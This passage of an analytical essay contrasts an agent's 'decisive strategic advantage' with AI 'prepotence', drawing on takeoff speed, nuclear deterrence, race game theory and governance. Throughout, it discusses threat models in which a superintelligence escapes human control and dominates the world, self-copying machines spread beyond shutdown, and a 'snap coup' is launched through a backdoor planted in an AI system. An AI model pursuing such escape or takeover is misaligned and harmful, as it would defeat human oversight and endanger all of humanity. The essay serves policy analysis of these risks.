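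Bostrom's argument that one project might come to dominate depends on the speed of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Leading technology projects have often been a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. That is usually too little to conquer anybody, but it could be enough if progress were very fast. Suppose a project's ability doubles every week once its takeoff begins, and its closest rival starts ten weeks later. The leader will then be ahead by a factor of:

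2¹⁰ = 1,024

If ability doubled only once a year, the same head start would give a lead of about 14% (2^(10/52) ≈ 1.14).

Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to use a decisive strategic advantage. One of his reasons, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, is that people hesitate to bet everything they own on a 50-50 chance of doubling it, while a machine might not. People also have moral objections to conquest. Pimpale writes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that several American hawks wanted a preventive war early in the Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. President Eisenhower refused, saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

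In a dissent that Katja Grace published with the summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano points out that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to take over the world. The group does better by selling its invention, and everyone else combined does more research than it can. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He considers such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

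### Could a slow takeoff give the same advantage?

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if takeoff were slow. He assumed that AI would be like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects making progress at once. He thought that a country 30 years ahead of all the others during the industrial revolution could have conquered them. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If technology advanced 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be equivalent to that 30-year lead, and if it advanced 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be.

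Leads of that size are fairly common, and a company can keep its secrets for three years more easily than a whole country can keep its own for 30. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a slow takeoff would include a project or AI system able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument. A lead measured in years shrinks automatically when everyone speeds up. Suppose the world produces 50 important ideas a year, and the leading project has 150 that nobody else knows, which is a three-year lead. If the pace rises to 500 ideas a year, the rest of the world can produce another 150 in under four months. To keep its three-year lead, the project would need 1,500 secret ideas. Kokotajlo concluded that this would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

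He still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely with AI than with earlier technologies, partly because a company would not have to fight a war. It might take over a government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give another reason to doubt that a slow takeoff would be enough. Other countries would see the leader pulling ahead and have time to steal its research or attack its data centres. This argument is convincing for a race between governments, but less so for a company that quietly gains influence over its own government, because the company may have won over the officials who ought to stop it.

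The speed of takeoff matters less for prepotence, which doesn't require anyone to be ahead. If ten projects advanced at the same rate, none could dominate the others, but people might still be unable to stop what their systems did together.

### Four differences

| | Decisive strategic advantage | Prepotence |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what has it? | An agent, such as a government, a company or an AI system that pursues goals | Any AI system or technology, with or without goals |
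| Over whom? | The agent's rivals | All living humans |
| What does it lead to? | The ability to dominate the world | A change at least as large as humanity's own impact on the Earth, which people cannot stop or reverse |
| Does anyone have to use it? | No, the ability is enough | No, but the system would have to cause the change if someone deployed it |

A decisive strategic advantage requires an agent, because only something that can pursue a plan can dominate the world. Katja Grace notes that all the copies of an AI program could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without having this advantage, because different people might control different copies, and the program would then not be "a strategic unit". Prepotence does not require a single agent, since competing systems can be prepotent together.

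A decisive strategic advantage is also relative to the agent's rivals. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Prepotence is instead relative to all of humanity, including the generals and engineers on the winning side.

Domination may require much more than destruction. According to the EA Forum page, an agent that dominates the world might have to be safe from future attacks as well as existing ones. A cult with a pathogen that would kill everyone, including its own members, could destroy humanity but could not rule it. An AI system could likewise make the Earth unsurvivable and then break down, even if it could never have governed anyone.

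In another respect, domination requires less than prepotence. A conqueror might demand only tribute and obedience, and leave the world's forests, farms and cities much as they were. Whether such a conquest would meet the impact condition depends on how much weight an assessor gives to political freedom.

Bostrom separates having a decisive strategic advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale thinks willingness should be part of the definition, since a weapon its owner would never use gives the owner no advantage. A pathogen that killed 99% of people and spared a chosen few might give a terrorist group a decisive advantage, but it would be useless to a democracy. Pimpale's version is closer to prepotence, which also depends on what a system would do as well as what it could do, but it makes the advantage harder to measure, because a new president might be willing to do things the old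 one was not.

### The four combinations

An AI system may or may not be prepotent, and an agent may or may not have a decisive strategic advantage, so there are four possible combinations. The table gives a hypothetical example of each.

| Example | Does anyone have a decisive strategic advantage? | Is the AI prepotent on the strict reading? |
|---|---|---|
| A government's AI can disarm every other country, and its operators can switch it off | Yes, the government | No |
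| A superintelligence defeats every army and rebuilds the Earth for its own purposes | Yes, the AI system | Yes |
| Mindless machines copy themselves across the planet faster than people can destroy them | No | Yes |
| AI gives one country much better drones, but its rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons | No | No |

The government in the first row might rule the world for centuries. Its AI would still not be prepotent on the strict reading, which assumes that all of humanity agrees to stop it, including the operators, who could switch it off. This holds only if the AI would reliably obey them and switching it off would end the transformation.

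The feasible-effort reading gives the same answer unless people have come to depend on the AI.

This distinction would not help the conquered countries, since the operators would not agree to turn the system off. Critch and Krueger's term "relatively prepotent", which describes one human population's position over another, fits this situation better. A government that worried only about prepotence could overlook a permanent world dictatorship if the dictator's staff could still turn the system off.

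In the second row, the superintelligence itself has the decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how a state with such an advantage could replace today's system of independent countries with a hierarchy. If the superintelligence escaped human control, it "might itself become the hierarch".

The machines in the third row cannot plan, so they cannot dominate anyone, and neither can the person who released them. A machine economy could also be prepotent without a ruler. Suppose it consisted of 1,000 automated companies of equal size, and any 50 could together defeat any other. No company could rule the others, but people might be unable to stop the economy as a whole.

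The economy itself might not count as a singleton, even though Bostrom uses "agency" broadly enough to include a shared moral code. A singleton can solve global coordination problems, and these companies might be unable to. For example, they could all be using up a mineral they all need, with none able to make the others slow down, so that neither humans nor the companies would control the economy.

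The last row is what *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, calls "subnuclear dominance". The leading country could use cyberweapons, new kinds of drones or devices that disable electronics to coerce its rivals, but it could not remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. Such an advantage could be extremely dangerous even though it crosses neither threshold.

A single failure could move the world from the first row to the second. Katzke and Futerman point out that people who want to race for superintelligence assume it could defeat the armies of the great powers. If so, losing control of it would endanger the country that built it along with everyone else. They also think such a system would be harder to control, because it could give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, leaving little time to develop safety methods.

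They are probably right, although people might be able to stop a system in ways that armies can't, such as by cutting its power. Its owners should rely less on these methods as the system gets stronger.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, a state would have to prevent or survive nuclear retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term "strategic monopoly" for when one state has upset the nuclear balance entirely and can do what it likes with its rivals.

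Deterrence works if a country can strike back, is willing to, and can do damage its attacker cares about. Pimpale argues that a decisive advantage must undermine at least one of these. AI might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, kill the leaders who would order retaliation, or run a missile defence that nothing gets through.

Success would have to be almost complete. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discussed the problem in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. According to a summary by the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, even a first strike that was 95% effective would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged. Against a country with 300 warheads, such a strike would leave about 15, enough to destroy several cities. If each warhead had the same independent chance of being destroyed, an attacker who wanted a 90% chance of destroying all 300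 would need that chance to be:

0.9^(1/300) ≈ 99.96%

Real warheads do not survive or fail independently. Sinking one submarine destroys all the missiles on board, but a mistake about how submarines hide could leave several submarines intact. A missile defence could also intercept some of the surviving warheads. Still, few attackers have ever had close to that much confidence in a new weapon, and an attacker could not rehearse this attack on the real target.

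The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that nuclear powers will remain vulnerable to each other even after AGI. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks countries could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and other scholars expect spies to erase any lead quickly. But Pimpale argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a large lead in AI could let a state disarm its rivals without suffering devastating retaliation.

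Fearon's position seems stronger for the next few years, because submarines are hard to find and mistakes would be catastrophic. It is much harder to be confident about a superintelligence decades ahead of its opponents. Rendall and colleagues point out that even the fear of a disarming strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

Nuclear weapons provide much less protection against a prepotent AI than against a state. Deterrence works on governments because they don't want to lose their cities and citizens. A self-copying machine has nothing to lose and cannot understand a threat, while a superintelligence might understand the threat but not care about the cities. People could still use nuclear weapons to attack the AI's machines, but Vermeer's study of electromagnetic pulses suggests that this might fail and would hurt people badly. So even if Fearon is right that no state can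 use AI to dominate the nuclear powers, AI might still escape the control of all of them.

### What should governments watch for?

A government worried about a rival's decisive advantage will compare countries by who has the most advanced chips, whose models are ahead and how well each side protects its secrets. This thinking already influences American politics. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, and President Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, think China does not yet appear to be racing for superintelligence and warn against provoking it to start.

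A race might lead to war before anyone wins. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that a strategic monopoly is possible, but warns that trying to get one could tempt rivals to act first. Pimpale notes that they could do so by cyberattack or bombing, and that AI projects are currently vulnerable to both. Good security doesn't solve the problem. Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals will keep up with a project if they can steal its work, and may attack it if they can't. In a war game they cite, countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

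Winning would also create a danger at home, because whoever controlled the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns of "snap coups", in which an engineer or hacker who had planted a backdoor in the system could suddenly take over the state. A government should therefore care how many people must approve orders to the system, as well as which country owns it.

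Katzke and Futerman think rival states could agree not to race, because each would prefer restraint if it expected the other to show restraint too. They illustrate this with made-up scores. If both countries hold back, each gets 10 points. If both race, each gets 1, and if only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is then the better choice if:

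10p > 2p + (1 − p), or p > 1/9

On these scores, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, that chance would have to be more than 50%. The case for cooperation therefore depends heavily on how bad winning would be and on whether each country can check what the other is doing.

A government worried about prepotence, rather than a decisive strategic advantage, would ask whether anyone could find all the copies of a system, how long people could live without it, and whether the machines could run their own power stations. It would ask this about its own and its allies' AI as well as its enemies', because a system out of human control is dangerous no matter who built it. It would also have to watch ordinary commercial systems, which might look harmless from a military standpoint.

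The doctrines paper helps explain why people who expect very powerful AI disagree about which of these dangers to prepare for. Supporters of what it calls the dominance doctrine expect the first country with superintelligence to rule the others. Supporters of the extinction doctrine expect the superintelligence to escape and probably kill everyone. The two groups largely agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its operators will be able to control it. A country racing for a decisive advantage is therefore relying on the control problem being solved in time.

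The two worries sometimes lead to opposite policies. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes it has a 10% chance of losing control. If the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence instead. An American government that considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction will go ahead, because a 10% chance of disaster is better than 20%.

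The answer changes if the government cares only about keeping AI under human control. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. If the United States waits, the chance that somebody loses control is:

0.20 × 0.10 = 2%

That is a fifth of the risk of going first. Most people would want to avoid both foreign domination and a loss of control, but they would have to decide how much worse extinction is. A government that uses "losing to AI" for both outcomes will probably get this decision wrong.

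Spreading AI widely creates a similar conflict. If many countries have equally good systems, none is likely to dominate the rest, but a dangerous system has more chances to escape, and more owners would have to agree to a shutdown. Putting all advanced AI in one closely guarded project would have the opposite effects.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a project seeking a strategic advantage might be much safer if it aimed for one specific capability instead of building a superintelligence and then deciding what to do with it. For example, a narrow missile-defence system would be easier to switch off than a superintelligence. But it would still frighten any country that relied on its own missiles for protection, so the risk of war would remain.
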